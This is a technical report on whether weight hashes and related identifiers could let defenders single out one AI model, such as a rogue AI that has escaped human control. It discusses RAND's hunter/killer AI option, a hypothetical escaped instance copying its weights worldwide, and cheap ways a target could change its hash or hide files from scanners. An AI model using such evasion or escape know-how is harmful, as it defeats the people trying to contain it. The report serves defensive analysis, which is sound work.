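# Hashes, signatures and hardware attestation as identifiers for targeting specific AI models

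## Model files, copies and running instances, and what targeting one of them requires

An AI model identifier is a value for checking whether a piece of software is a particular known model. Discussions of AI security draw on three kinds. A weight hash is a short fixed-length value computed from the exact bytes of a model's weights. A provenance signature is a digital signature by which the holder of a cryptographic key vouches for a model's files or their origin. An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about which software or data was loaded on that hardware.

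People ordinarily use such values to confirm that a download arrived intact or that a file comes from its stated publisher. A defender could also use them to act against one model and leave every other model alone. Identity-keyed targeting means acting against a system because its identifier is on a list, whatever the system is doing. A blocklist holds the identifiers to act against, and an allowlist holds those to leave alone. Whether this can work depends first on what "model" means, because the word covers several different objects.

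### What a model consists of

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly. The architecture specifies how a computer combines the weights with an input, including the number and order of the layers of arithmetic. Weights and architecture together determine what the model computes. Both are stored on disk as files, which do nothing until a computer loads them into memory and carries out the calculation.

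A running instance is one execution of a model, with its own instructions, tools and context (the text it has received so far). Many instances can share the same weights and still behave very differently. For example, one may have instructions to summarise letters while another has access to a payment system.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an interface where customers send and receive text. Customers never see the weights, and the provider can replace them without changing the service's name.

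### One invented model and its descendants

Tansy, a hypothetical open-weight model, has 8 billion weights. Its developer stores each weight in 16 bits, for a total of 16 gigabytes, and publishes the files on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. A university downloads them and now has a copy identical to the original in every byte. If the developer later withdraws Tansy, the university's copy still works.

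A volunteer wants Tansy to run on ordinary laptops. She quantizes it, storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, and saves the result in a different file format. The new file takes about 4 gigabytes. It gives answers close to the original's, but its bytes differ almost throughout. Real conversions can go further. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a one-bit version of a model with 27 billion weights that takes 3.9 gigabytes and runs on a laptop; at 16 bits per weight it would need 54. Developers also quantize their own models. The same report lists official quantized versions of Tencent's Hy3 within eleven days of its release.

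An insurance company fine-tunes Tansy by continuing its training on the company's own correspondence, which slightly changes many of the weights. It could instead have trained an adapter, a small separate set of weights that loads beside the base model and changes its behaviour but leaves the base file unchanged. Adapters are now the common method for models that generate text or images. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that about half of the models built on an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion used adapters, while the overwhelming majority of those built on Llama 3 and other newer generative models do.

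The volunteer's file and the insurer's model are both derivatives, meaning models made from existing ones by fine-tuning, quantization, conversion or merging (combining the weights of several models).

A student runs the volunteer's file offline on her laptop to correct essays. The insurer runs forty instances of its fine-tuned version on its own servers to answer customers. A hosting company loads the original weights and sells access under the name "Swift Assistant". One of its customers gives an instance a web browser and an email account.

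| Deployment | Same bytes as the published Tansy? | Descends from Tansy? | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's laptop | No | Yes | The student |
| Insurer's servers | No | Yes | The insurer |
| "Swift Assistant" | Yes | Yes, unaltered | The hosting company |

Whether all three run "the same model" depends on whether we compare bytes, descent or behaviour. Only the hosted service runs a byte-for-byte copy of Tansy, although its customers may never have heard the name. All three run models descended from Tansy, and the student's version probably behaves more like the original than the insurer's does. The instance with the browser has exactly the same weights as every other instance on the host's machines, but it is the only one that can send email.

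People who count models often face this ambiguity. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. When a third party had adapted one model from another, they had to decide whether to credit downloads to the adapted model or to its base. They call both choices valid and choose between them depending on the analysis. The choice matters for their list of the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The names of four mark them as conversions or repackagings of other developers' models, and one image generator appears twice, the second time as an "archive".

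The size of a single model family can nearly double depending on which models are counted. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, in March 2026, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face analysis that gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day during the first seven months of the year.

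*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) drew family trees for 1.86 million models and found that models in the same family share more traits than models from different families. But this resemblance is a matter of degree, and an identifier for targeting has to give a yes-or-no answer.

### Hunter/killer AI and the question of recognition

People most want to strike one AI system and nothing else when there is an emergency. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that was spreading across the world and posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. He defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss-of-control event, in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor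 users intended.

Two of Vermeer's options would affect nearly all systems, not only the AI. One is to detonate nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The other is a global internet shutdown, which would disrupt essential services and could at best contain the AI without removing it. The remaining option is tool AI, meaning narrow models whose designers have removed or restricted their agency. Vermeer regards it as more targeted and more likely to work than the other two, but also as "highly speculative".

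He describes two forms of it. "Digital vermin" would replicate and use up the computing resources that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread to the systems that the rogue AI had reached and eradicate it there. Digital vermin could, in principle, work without distinguishing the rogue AI from other software, because they consume whatever computing power is available. A hunter/killer AI has to make that distinction, because otherwise it would delete the wrong software or nothing at all.

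Vermeer sets out three minimum requirements for a hunter/killer AI. It must have the offensive cyber capability to establish itself on new systems, be strong enough to disrupt, contain or eradicate an adaptable adversary, and stay under human control or be effectively aligned with humans. He does not list a way to recognise the target, though he may consider that part of hunting, and he presents the analysis as preliminary. His definition of a rogue AI does not provide a way to recognise the target either, because it identifies a system by what it has done. A hunter on an unfamiliar computer could inspect files and running processes, but would usually have no record of what each had done elsewhere.

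Suppose the "Swift Assistant" instance with the browser escapes control and copies its weights to machines around the world. A hunter that looks for Tansy's published weights would find those copies, but also the university's and the hosting company's, which are byte-for-byte identical. A hunter that looks for everything descended from Tansy would also harm the student and the insurer. Its instructions, tools and accumulated context set the escaped instance apart, but these change with every message it processes.

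Someone must also work out which system to hunt before any list can exist. RAND ran an exercise four times in which players acted as the principals of the US National Security Council responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) identify attribution (establishing who or what is behind an attack) as a key analytical need.

### A restriction in the tool and a rule for its users

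The designer of a dangerous tool can confine it to one target by building it so that it does not work against anything else. Alternatively, the people in charge of a tool that would work against many targets can adopt a rule about when to use it.

For Tansy, a built-in restriction might be a removal program that computes the hash of each weight file it finds and stops unless the hash matches a stored value. A rule of use would instead leave the program able to delete any model but order operators to run it only on escaped copies of Tansy. The built-in check restricts a careless operator or a thief as much as the owner, as long as nobody rewrites the program. But it can use only information the program can read on the spot, and if someone enters the wrong hash, it will delete the wrong model every time. A rule can take account of far more, such as evidence of what the system has done, the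 likely effect on bystanders, or a second official's opinion, but it works only while people obey it.

Vermeer suspects that strength and control may be incompatible in an AI built to hunt rogue AIs. A hunter independent enough to beat a rogue AI may be impossible to restrain, and guardrails tight enough to restrain it may leave it too weak to win. Much of the appeal of identifiers is that they seem to offer a way out, since a hunter with a built-in restriction to one target could be as strong as its designers liked and still be harmless to everything else.

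Vermeer writes that an embedded kill switch for digital vermin would be desirable, but that it might also be a vulnerability that the rogue AI could discover and exploit. A built-in check has a similar weakness, because a target that learns what the check looks for knows what to change about itself.

### Five conditions for aiming well

How accurately a built-in restriction targets a model depends on the identifier its designer ties it to. The following list of five conditions was compiled for this report and does not appear in any source.

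1. The target carries the identifier.
2. Nothing else carries it.
3. Whoever is aiming can read it without the target's help.
4. The target can shed it only at a high cost.
5. It goes together with hostility.

A measure that relies on an identifier will miss a target that lacks it. The volunteer's four-bit Tansy has a different hash from the published files, so a check for the published files' hash won't detect it, even if the four-bit version is the one doing the damage.

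If other systems share the target's identifier, the measure hits bystanders too. This is a serious problem with popular open-weight models. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, 2,875 much-downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, an average of several hundred thousand each. Automated software makes many of those downloads, and many leave no lasting copy, but an attacker who runs such a model unaltered still has the same weights as a great many people who have done nothing wrong. An opponent could also try to plant the identifier on an innocent system to get that system targeted.

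A model's files can carry an identifier that outsiders cannot read. The hosting company's files have exactly the same hash as the published Tansy, but customers cannot find this out because the interface returns only text. An investigator needs access to the machine or an honest answer from whoever controls it. If the target controls the machine, its answer is weak evidence unless something prevents it from lying.

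How long an identifier stays useful depends on how hard it is to change. Some model identifiers are almost as easy to change as a coat, while others are closer to fingerprints, which people can hardly change. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI would be an adaptable adversary with considerable computing resources, so an identifier that is only inconvenient to change would not identify it for long.

The last condition, hostility, concerns the reason for acting. It can mean that a system is disposed to cause harm, that somebody uses it to cause harm, or that its instructions direct it to cause harm. A harmful disposition may lie in the weights, in which case a match on the weights gives some information about it. Harmful use depends on the operator, and harmful direction depends on the instructions given to one running instance, and neither necessarily changes the weights. Some purposes do not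 require hostility. If a company wants every stolen copy of its unpublished weights deleted, the theft is the reason for acting, and it applies regardless of what the copies are used for.

The conditions also conflict. A designer who worries about missing the target can choose a looser identifier that matches a whole family of models. An ordinary fine-tune no longer escapes it, but for a family like Qwen it would match between 113,000 and 200,000 models by Hugging Face's March 2026 count, nearly all of them made by people with no connection to the target. An exact identifier avoids matching those models, but it also misses a target whose operator has run the weights through a freely available quantization program.

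## Weight hashes and what a match proves

A weight hash is the most exact identifier available for an AI model because, for practical purposes, it matches only one sequence of bytes. Cryptographers designed hash functions to detect changes in data, which explains most of what a weight hash can and cannot do for a defender.

### How a cryptographic hash function works

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The usual choice for model files is SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in its *Secure Hash Standard* (2012). It accepts any input shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits, or about 2.3 billion gigabytes, and returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits.

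The program pads the input to a multiple of 512 bits, cuts it into 512-bit blocks, and sets eight working values to fixed starting numbers. It then mixes the blocks into the working values one at a time by shifting, combining and adding bits. The values left after the last block are the hash. Tansy, the invented model from the previous section, is 16 gigabytes, or 250 million blocks. The procedure is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who hashes the same bytes gets the same result.

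NIST's *Hash Functions* page defines three security properties, each of which concerns something that nobody can feasibly compute:

- Preimage resistance: given only a hash, nobody can find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can find a different input with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: nobody can find any two different inputs that share a hash.

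Preimage resistance lets a company put the hash of its stolen, unreleased weights on a public blocklist without revealing the weights. Second-preimage resistance stops an opponent from building a model with the same hash as an innocent one and getting that hash listed so that a defender strikes the innocent model. Collision resistance matters when one party prepares both files. Without it, a developer could make a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one onto an allowlist, and then deploy the harmful one.

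Collisions are the easiest of the three to find because the attacker can choose both inputs. Finding one for SHA-256 by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, compared with about 2²⁵⁶ for a preimage. Second preimages become slightly easier to find as inputs grow longer. For a file of Tansy's size, finding one would take about 2²²⁸ attempts, still far beyond any computer.

### Why two hashes cannot be close

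Changing one bit of the input to SHA-256 flips about half of the 256 output bits on average, in a pattern that nobody can predict without computing the hash. For example, "h" and "H" differ by a single bit in the standard text encoding, but the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Hash functions are designed to give similar files unrelated hashes. If similar files had similar hashes, a forger could alter a file a little at a time, keeping each change that brought its hash closer to the desired value, until it matched. With this design, slightly changing one of Tansy's 8 billion weights produces a hash no closer to the original than an unrelated file's would be. A defender therefore cannot detect slightly altered copies by accepting similar hashes as matches.

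Perceptual hashing, by contrast, gives similar inputs similar values, and a verifier counts how many bits differ. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using it to compare private fingerprints that owners derive from their models. The comparison therefore tolerates small changes, but a close result indicates only a degree of similarity and doesn't show that two files are identical.

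### What happened to MD5 and SHA-1

Researchers published collisions for MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, in 2004. NIST first specified SHA-1 in 1995, and researchers announced a serious attack on its collision resistance in 2005. *Hash functions*, a documentation page from the security company SandboxAQ, dates the first full SHA-1 collision to February 2017, when the Dutch research institute CWI and Google announced it. NIST plans to complete the move away from SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

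Both functions lost collision resistance first. According to SandboxAQ, the best preimage attacks on SHA-1 reach only 48 of its 80 rounds and would need about 2¹⁵⁰ steps. An old list of SHA-1 hashes would therefore still give some protection against an outsider imitating an existing model, but little against a developer who prepared a matching pair in advance. SandboxAQ reports no practical attacks on SHA-256. If one appeared, whoever maintained a list of SHA-256 hashes would need the original files to compute new hashes, since nobody can convert one kind of hash into another.

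### Hashing a model made of many files

Large models usually come as several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such bundles from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The format includes a manifest that lists every file with its hash, and one digital signature covers the whole manifest.

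Hashing the manifest gives a single value for the complete model. If any file changes, its entry in the manifest changes, and so does the manifest's hash. This is convenient for someone checking a download, but it can mislead a defender. If the manifest covers a read-me file, correcting a spelling mistake in that file changes the model's overall hash even though every weight is the same. A blocklist would work better with hashes of the weight files.

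Hashes can also cover parts of a model smaller than a file. Model software stores weights in tensors (rectangular arrays of numbers), and each layer has one or more. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that can compute a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model. The paper suggests using the layer hashes to audit fine-tuning that changes some layers and freezes the rest, because the frozen layers keep their hashes.

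Sentry can combine the pieces with a Merkle tree. It cuts the data into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each one. It then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. Tansy would have about 2 million blocks and 21 levels of pairing. If one block changed, the program would need to rehash only that block and the 21 values on its path to the root. No block's hash depends on another's, so a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of small calculations at once, can hash many blocks in parallel.

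Sentry's other method, lattice hashing, adds the block hashes together and discards any overflow. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the program first mixes each block's position into its hash so that rearranging the blocks changes the result.

All these methods give different hashes for the same weights, so two investigators who use different methods may conclude that identical models differ. A useful list entry therefore has to record the hash function, the block size, the order of the tensors, and whether the program read a file or the weights in memory. A fixed method gives stable results. Gan and Ghodsi got identical hashes when they ran theirs on four types of Nvidia GPU.

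### How long hashing takes

The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. The fastest Merkle-tree version of Sentry, running on a workstation GPU, was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor. The smallest gain was for SHA-256 on the small model GPT2, and the largest was for SHA-3, a newer hash function, on GPT2-XL. A 269-fold speedup would cut a 26-second job to about a tenth of a second. SHA-256 gained less because many ordinary processors have built-in instructions for it.

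GPT2-XL is small by current standards. At the slowest rate measured for it on an ordinary processor, hashing Tansy would take about 48 seconds and hashing a one-terabyte model about 50 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes on an ordinary processor and at seconds on a GPU. It also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes, which implies a faster rate of roughly 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. The paper's figures are best read as rough estimates.

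At any of these speeds, computing time is a minor obstacle for a defender who can already read the files. Someone searching a large disk can save work by checking file sizes first, since files of different sizes cannot have the same bytes. Size alone cannot confirm a match, as *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for three Kenyan languages, notes about its own checks. The project's download programs compared each finished model's SHA-256 hash with an expected value and rejected any file that differed.

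### The chance of an accidental match

Suppose a blocklist holds a billion SHA-256 hashes and a scanner comes across a file unrelated to any of them. The file's hash is in effect a random pick from 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷. A billion of those values are on the list, so the probability of a false match is

10⁹ / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶⁹.

If a scanner checked a million billion unrelated files, the expected number of false matches would be less than 10⁻⁵³. A programming error, a faulty memory chip or a clerk who lists the wrong file is far more likely to cause a mistaken strike.

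The figure depends on comparing the whole hash. Software often displays only the first eight characters, which represent 32 bits. If a program checked files against a billion hashes shortened this way, an unrelated file would match one about one time in five.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the investigator has the same bytes that someone hashed when making the list, unless the hash function has been broken.

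A hash match proves only what the weights were when they were read. Spoczynski and Melara describe how, when an ordinary processor checks a model and a GPU then runs it, an attacker with access to the GPU's memory could alter the weights in between. A match on a file also doesn't show whether anyone has ever run it. If someone has, the hash doesn't reveal the instance's instructions, its tools, or any adapter loaded alongside the weights.

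A match also doesn't show that the list is right. Gan and Ghodsi point out that Hugging Face model pages may give a hash for each file if the provider supplies one, but that readers have no certain way to verify such information. If an investigator mistakes the university's harmless fine-tune for an escaped model and lists its hash, the scanner will find that fine-tune every time. Provenance signatures, covered in a later section, partly address this by showing who vouched for a hash.

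A failed match proves only that the bytes differ somewhere. The file could be an unrelated model or the target with one weight changed. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which develops a way to use models' weights to trace their descent, notes that cryptographic hashes no longer match after any change to the weights.

This matters more for a blocklist than for download checks, the usual use of hashes. A tampered download passes the check only if its hash matches the expected one, and the three security properties make such a match infeasible to forge. A model on a blocklist escapes detection if its hash no longer matches the listed one, and none of the three properties makes that difficult. They do help with an allowlist, because a hostile model could pass as an approved one only with a forged match.

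### Who can read the weights

Computing a weight hash requires every byte of the weights, so a customer of "Swift Assistant" cannot do it. The customer could ask the assistant for its hash, but the answer would be unverified. Most running instances cannot read their own weight files, so the model might output a plausible but made-up string. If the operator gave it a tool for reading files, the operator would also control which files it could read. Tansy's real hash is public, so any server could return it while running something else.

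A challenger who has a copy of Tansy could set a harder test by sending a fresh random number and asking for the hash of that number followed by the weights. The answer can't be computed from the public hash, so a correct one would show that the server, or somebody it can contact, has the weights. But a dishonest operator could keep a copy of Tansy for answering challenges and serve customers another model, or could ignore the request.

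Outsiders without access to the weights can test a model's behaviour instead. In the method from *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the verifier puts short questions many times to a trusted deployment of the model that a service claims to run, and records how often each one-token answer (a word or part of a word) comes up. The verifier then puts the same questions to the service and accepts the claim if the average divergence between the two sets of frequencies is below a chosen threshold. The result is statistical, and tightening the threshold to reject more impostors also rejects more genuine models.

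Cryptographic proofs can link a service's answers to particular weights more firmly. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them in advance much as a hash does. The provider can then prove that a response was computed with those weights. *Sable* (2026) describes such a proof for open-weight models. Anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights, so customers need not trust the registry that lists it. The proofs in *Sable*'s current system reveal parts of the computation, so using it for a closed model would expose the weights. A closed model would need a commitment that also hides them.

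Both schemes suit a provider that wants to demonstrate its honesty, because the provider has to run the program that produces the proofs. If an escaped copy of Tansy is running on a criminal's server, nobody there has any reason to run the proof program. A missing proof would not identify the model, since most services do not supply one.

### The authenticity entry in the EU's documentation form

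The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which The Decoder describes as voluntary, also distinguishes between models that people can download and models that run only as a service. Its *Model Documentation Form*, which providers fill in, has an entry headed "Model authenticity" for evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity, where available. Its examples are "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" and, for a service, the web address through which customers reach it.

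An official who has the hash of an open-weight model can download the files and check them against it. A service's address shows where to send requests, but the provider can replace the weights behind it without changing the address. The entry also lets the provider choose the hash function and which files to hash, so an official would need those details before repeating the calculation.

The form marks this entry for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not for companies that build products on the model. Even the authorities receive it only when the AI Office requests it and states a legal basis and purpose. The form therefore does not create a standing public register of model hashes; its purpose is supervision. A defender could put the hashes on a blocklist or an allowlist, but would first have to obtain them.

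### Weight hashes and the first three conditions for aiming

The first condition for accurate targeting is that the target carries the identifier. If an escaped instance copies its weight files unaltered to other machines, every copy matches the listed hash. Once someone quantizes, fine-tunes or otherwise changes a copy, neither it nor any copies made from it will match. The next section examines how easily that happens.

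The second condition is that nothing else has the same identifier. A hash of published weights fails it, because every unaltered download of Tansy has the same hash as the escaped copy.

Weight hashes work much better for identifying stolen weights that the developer never released. The developer knows which machines should hold them, so a match anywhere else almost certainly means a stolen copy. An allowlist of the developer's own machines would protect the legitimate copies. Few other situations suit a weight hash so well, but the hash stops matching once the thief alters the file.

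The third condition is that the defender can read the identifier without the target's help. A hosting company can scan its own disks for a listed hash, and police can scan a computer they have seized. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would first have to establish itself on each machine. Even then, the weights might be on an encrypted disk, or only in memory and divided among several GPUs. If the target controls the operating system, it can hide the files or show the scanner harmless ones instead. A reliable reading therefore requires more control over the machine than the target has. A defender with that much control can already shut the target down, so the hash is mainly useful for confirming which of the models on the machine to stop.

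## How fine-tuning, quantization and re-encoding change a model's hash

Anyone who can edit a model's files can give the model a new hash, and the easiest ways take seconds. Whether the old hash still matches anything depends partly on what the defender hashed. A whole-file hash covers every byte of a file, including any descriptive text, while a per-tensor hash covers only the numbers in one tensor, so it stays the same when the rest of the file changes.

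### Editing, splitting and converting the files

Model files contain more than weights. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a safetensors file has a header followed by raw data. The header gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and can also hold free text. GGUF, the format for llama.cpp (a popular program for running models on ordinary computers), also stores descriptive entries alongside tensors.

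If the volunteer who converted Tansy spends a few seconds editing the description inside her file, the whole-file hash changes but every tensor keeps its hash. The llama.cpp developers provide a tool, *llama-gguf-hash*, that can hash each tensor separately for people who want to check whether the weights are still the same after a metadata update. Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2025), a manual page for the tool, lists an option for checking a file against a manifest. Anyone using the tool for a blocklist would have to select SHA-256, because the default is xxh64, a fast 64-bit hash that offers no protection against forgery.

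Some metadata affects a model's behaviour. A GGUF file can include a chat template, a pattern for arranging a user's messages into the text the model receives. Editing the template can change the model's answers considerably without changing any tensor's hash.

The number of weight files can change too. Tansy could be stored as one 16-gigabyte file or four 4-gigabyte files, and converting between the two takes about as long as copying the model. Converting changes every whole-file hash but leaves the tensors and the model's behaviour the same.

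Converting a model from safetensors to GGUF can also leave its weights unchanged. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) repeated one such conversion for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They reproduced the published file bit for bit using the converter version the publisher named. A newer version produced the same tensor data but different metadata, which changed the whole-file hash.

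Changing the number type affects the tensors too. Many developers store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. Converting a BF16 weight to FP32, a 32-bit format, appends 16 zero bits. The value stays the same, but the file doubles in size and every tensor has a new hash. A defender can get around this by converting all weights to FP32 before hashing them. That doesn't help when the earlier conversion lost information, as it can between BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format with a narrower range.

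### Reordering the hidden units

A feed-forward layer, one of the main parts of a language model, turns its input into a longer list of intermediate values, called hidden units, and combines these into an output. The order of the units doesn't affect the output as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

For example, a layer might have two hidden units and an input of 3. Unit A multiplies the input by 2 and unit B multiplies it by 4, giving 6 and 12. The layer then multiplies A's value by 5 and B's by 1 and adds the results to get 30 + 12 = 42. The file stores the incoming weights as (2, 4) and the outgoing weights as (5, 1). If someone puts B before A, the file's bytes change because it now holds (4, 2) and (1, 5), but the layer still outputs 12 + 30 = 42.

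Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write a full-sized layer as

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and φ is the activation function, a fixed operation that the layer applies to each hidden unit separately. A permutation matrix P reorders the units. The reordered layer has W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ reverses the reordering. Since φ treats every unit separately, it makes no difference whether P comes before or after it:

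W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = FF(x).

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the number of possible orders for d hidden units as d!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to d. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of open-weight models from the French company Mistral AI, gives a width of 14,336 hidden units for the feed-forward layers of its 8-billion-weight model. These layers have a third weight matrix, whose rows must move together with those of W₁, but the argument is otherwise the same. The number of equivalent orders for one layer is

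14,336! ≈ 2¹⁷⁷²⁶⁸,

or 2 to the power of 177,268. SHA-256 has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a great many of these orders must share a hash, though nobody can feasibly find two that do. As *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out, the order in one feed-forward layer is independent of the order in the others, so the counts multiply. The 34 layers of the Ministral model together have about 2 to the power of 6 million equivalent orders.

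Swapping just two units in a layer changes the model's hash. A program can make the swap in about the time it takes to copy the model, without training data or a GPU. Among the individual tensor hashes, only those for the affected layer change.

In exact arithmetic, the reordered model would give identical outputs. But computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In a reordered layer, the computer adds the same 14,336 products in a different order, so the total may differ slightly.

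Small differences of this kind occasionally change a word in a model's output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four unaltered models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The models always chose the most likely next token. In one example with BF16 arithmetic, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups with BF16, and zero with FP32.

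Yuan and colleagues did not test reordered models. But reordering affects the same kind of sum, so a reordered copy's outputs should differ from the original's much as the original's outputs differ between machines. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different GPU designs may also group the parts of a sum differently. An investigator who ran both copies under identical conditions might notice a difference, because a fixed calculation repeats exactly. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same bits every time. A customer of a remote service cannot control those conditions and could not tell a reordered Tansy from an ordinary one on another GPU.

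### Quantizing the same weights on two computers

An ordinary processor can usually quantize a model of Tansy's size in minutes. In the GGUF formats that Liu and Tsai studied, the quantization program divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, which gives approximately the original weight when multiplied by the scale. With a scale of 0.02, for example, the code 7 stands for 0.14. In most of these formats, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error over the block.

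After a model is quantized, the original hashes no longer match, and a defender can't always predict the new ones, because two people who quantize the same file with the same settings can get different results. Liu and Tsai tested this with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. They built the same release of llama.cpp on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor (the kind in most PCs), and quantized one identical file on both into four types. Each computer produced the same bytes in all ten repetitions, but the two computers' files differed for three of the four types. They matched only for Q8_0, an 8-bit type for which the program does no scale search.

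The cause is how the compiler handles calculations of the form a × b + c. A processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both in a single step and round once. The compiler used the single step on the Arm computer and separate steps on the x86 computer. When two candidate scales are almost equally good, the difference in rounding can change which one is chosen, and a different scale can change the codes in its block. About one byte in 800 differed among the scales and one in 3,000 among the codes, while the metadata was identical. Compiling without the single-step method made all four types match on both computers.

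The differences had no measurable effect on quality. Liu and Tsai compared two 4-bit files, one from each compiler setting, by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The scores were 10.750 and 10.744, and the gap of 0.006 is close to its standard error of 0.005, so it may be chance. They measured quality for only one model and one quantization type, but the two compiler settings also produced different bytes for models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

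Outsiders usually can't find out which conditions produced a given file. Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that had no GGUF weight file, and examined one file from each of the other 198. They checked whether a third party could obtain what it would need to repeat the quantization:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantization program
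- any calibration data, meaning statistics that show which weights matter most
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, its settings and the type of processor

None of the 198 repositories recorded the build environment, either in the file or on the model's page, and the GGUF format has no field for it. Nineteen pages named the llama.cpp release, and one gave some of the build settings. The weights and calibration data were in principle available for 148 of the repositories, so for most of them the missing record was the only obstacle to reproducing the file.

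A file may still be reproducible when its record is missing. Liu and Tsai next tried to reproduce eight quantized files, two from each of four repositories by a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one file exactly. After they added two missing details, the compiler setting and the recipe that assigns a number format to each tensor, they reproduced seven of the eight on the x86 computer and five on the Arm computer.

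The file that failed on both computers came from an older llama.cpp release, which compiles differently depending on the processor of the computer that builds it. None of the six builds tested matched more than 170 of the file's 339 tensors. The other two files that failed on the Arm computer each differed in one tensor, where blocks of zeros had different codes for the same values.

Reproducing a quantized model often depended on having the quantization recipe. The publisher offered the smallest model in 23 quantized types. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of them from the type's name alone, but with the recipe they reproduced all 23 on x86.

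These comparisons used hashes of the tensor data without the metadata, because the quantization program records the calibration file's local path in the metadata. Two people who quantize a model identically can therefore get different whole-file hashes if their folder names differ.

Honest users produce new hashes without meaning to. If one volunteer quantizes Tansy on a Mac and another on a PC, a blocklist containing the first file's hash may miss the second file. An unfamiliar hash is therefore weak evidence of evasion, and a defender who acted against every model missing from an allowlist would mostly hit people who had made an ordinary conversion. A developer's signature on the original weights does not cover the volunteers' files.

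The cross-computer test used one model and two processor-compiler combinations, so it shows that such differences occur but not how often. However, 154 of the 198 popular files use types that involve a scale search, and every such type Liu and Tsai tested differed between the two computers under default settings.

### Merging, fine-tuning and distilling

A simple merge takes a weighted average of two models' weights. If a weight is 0.2 in Tansy and 0.4 in another model, an equal merge gives 0.3. A program can do this in minutes without training, and nearly every tensor gets a new hash. The merged model usually behaves like some mixture of its parents, but it can also be useless, particularly when the parents don't descend from the same model. Theus and colleagues explain that models trained separately can look dissimilar because their units are in different orders or their internal values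 are rotated relative to each other. Their method aligns two models before interpolating between them. A merge that is 99% Tansy and 1% a close relative would behave almost exactly like Tansy but have a different hash.

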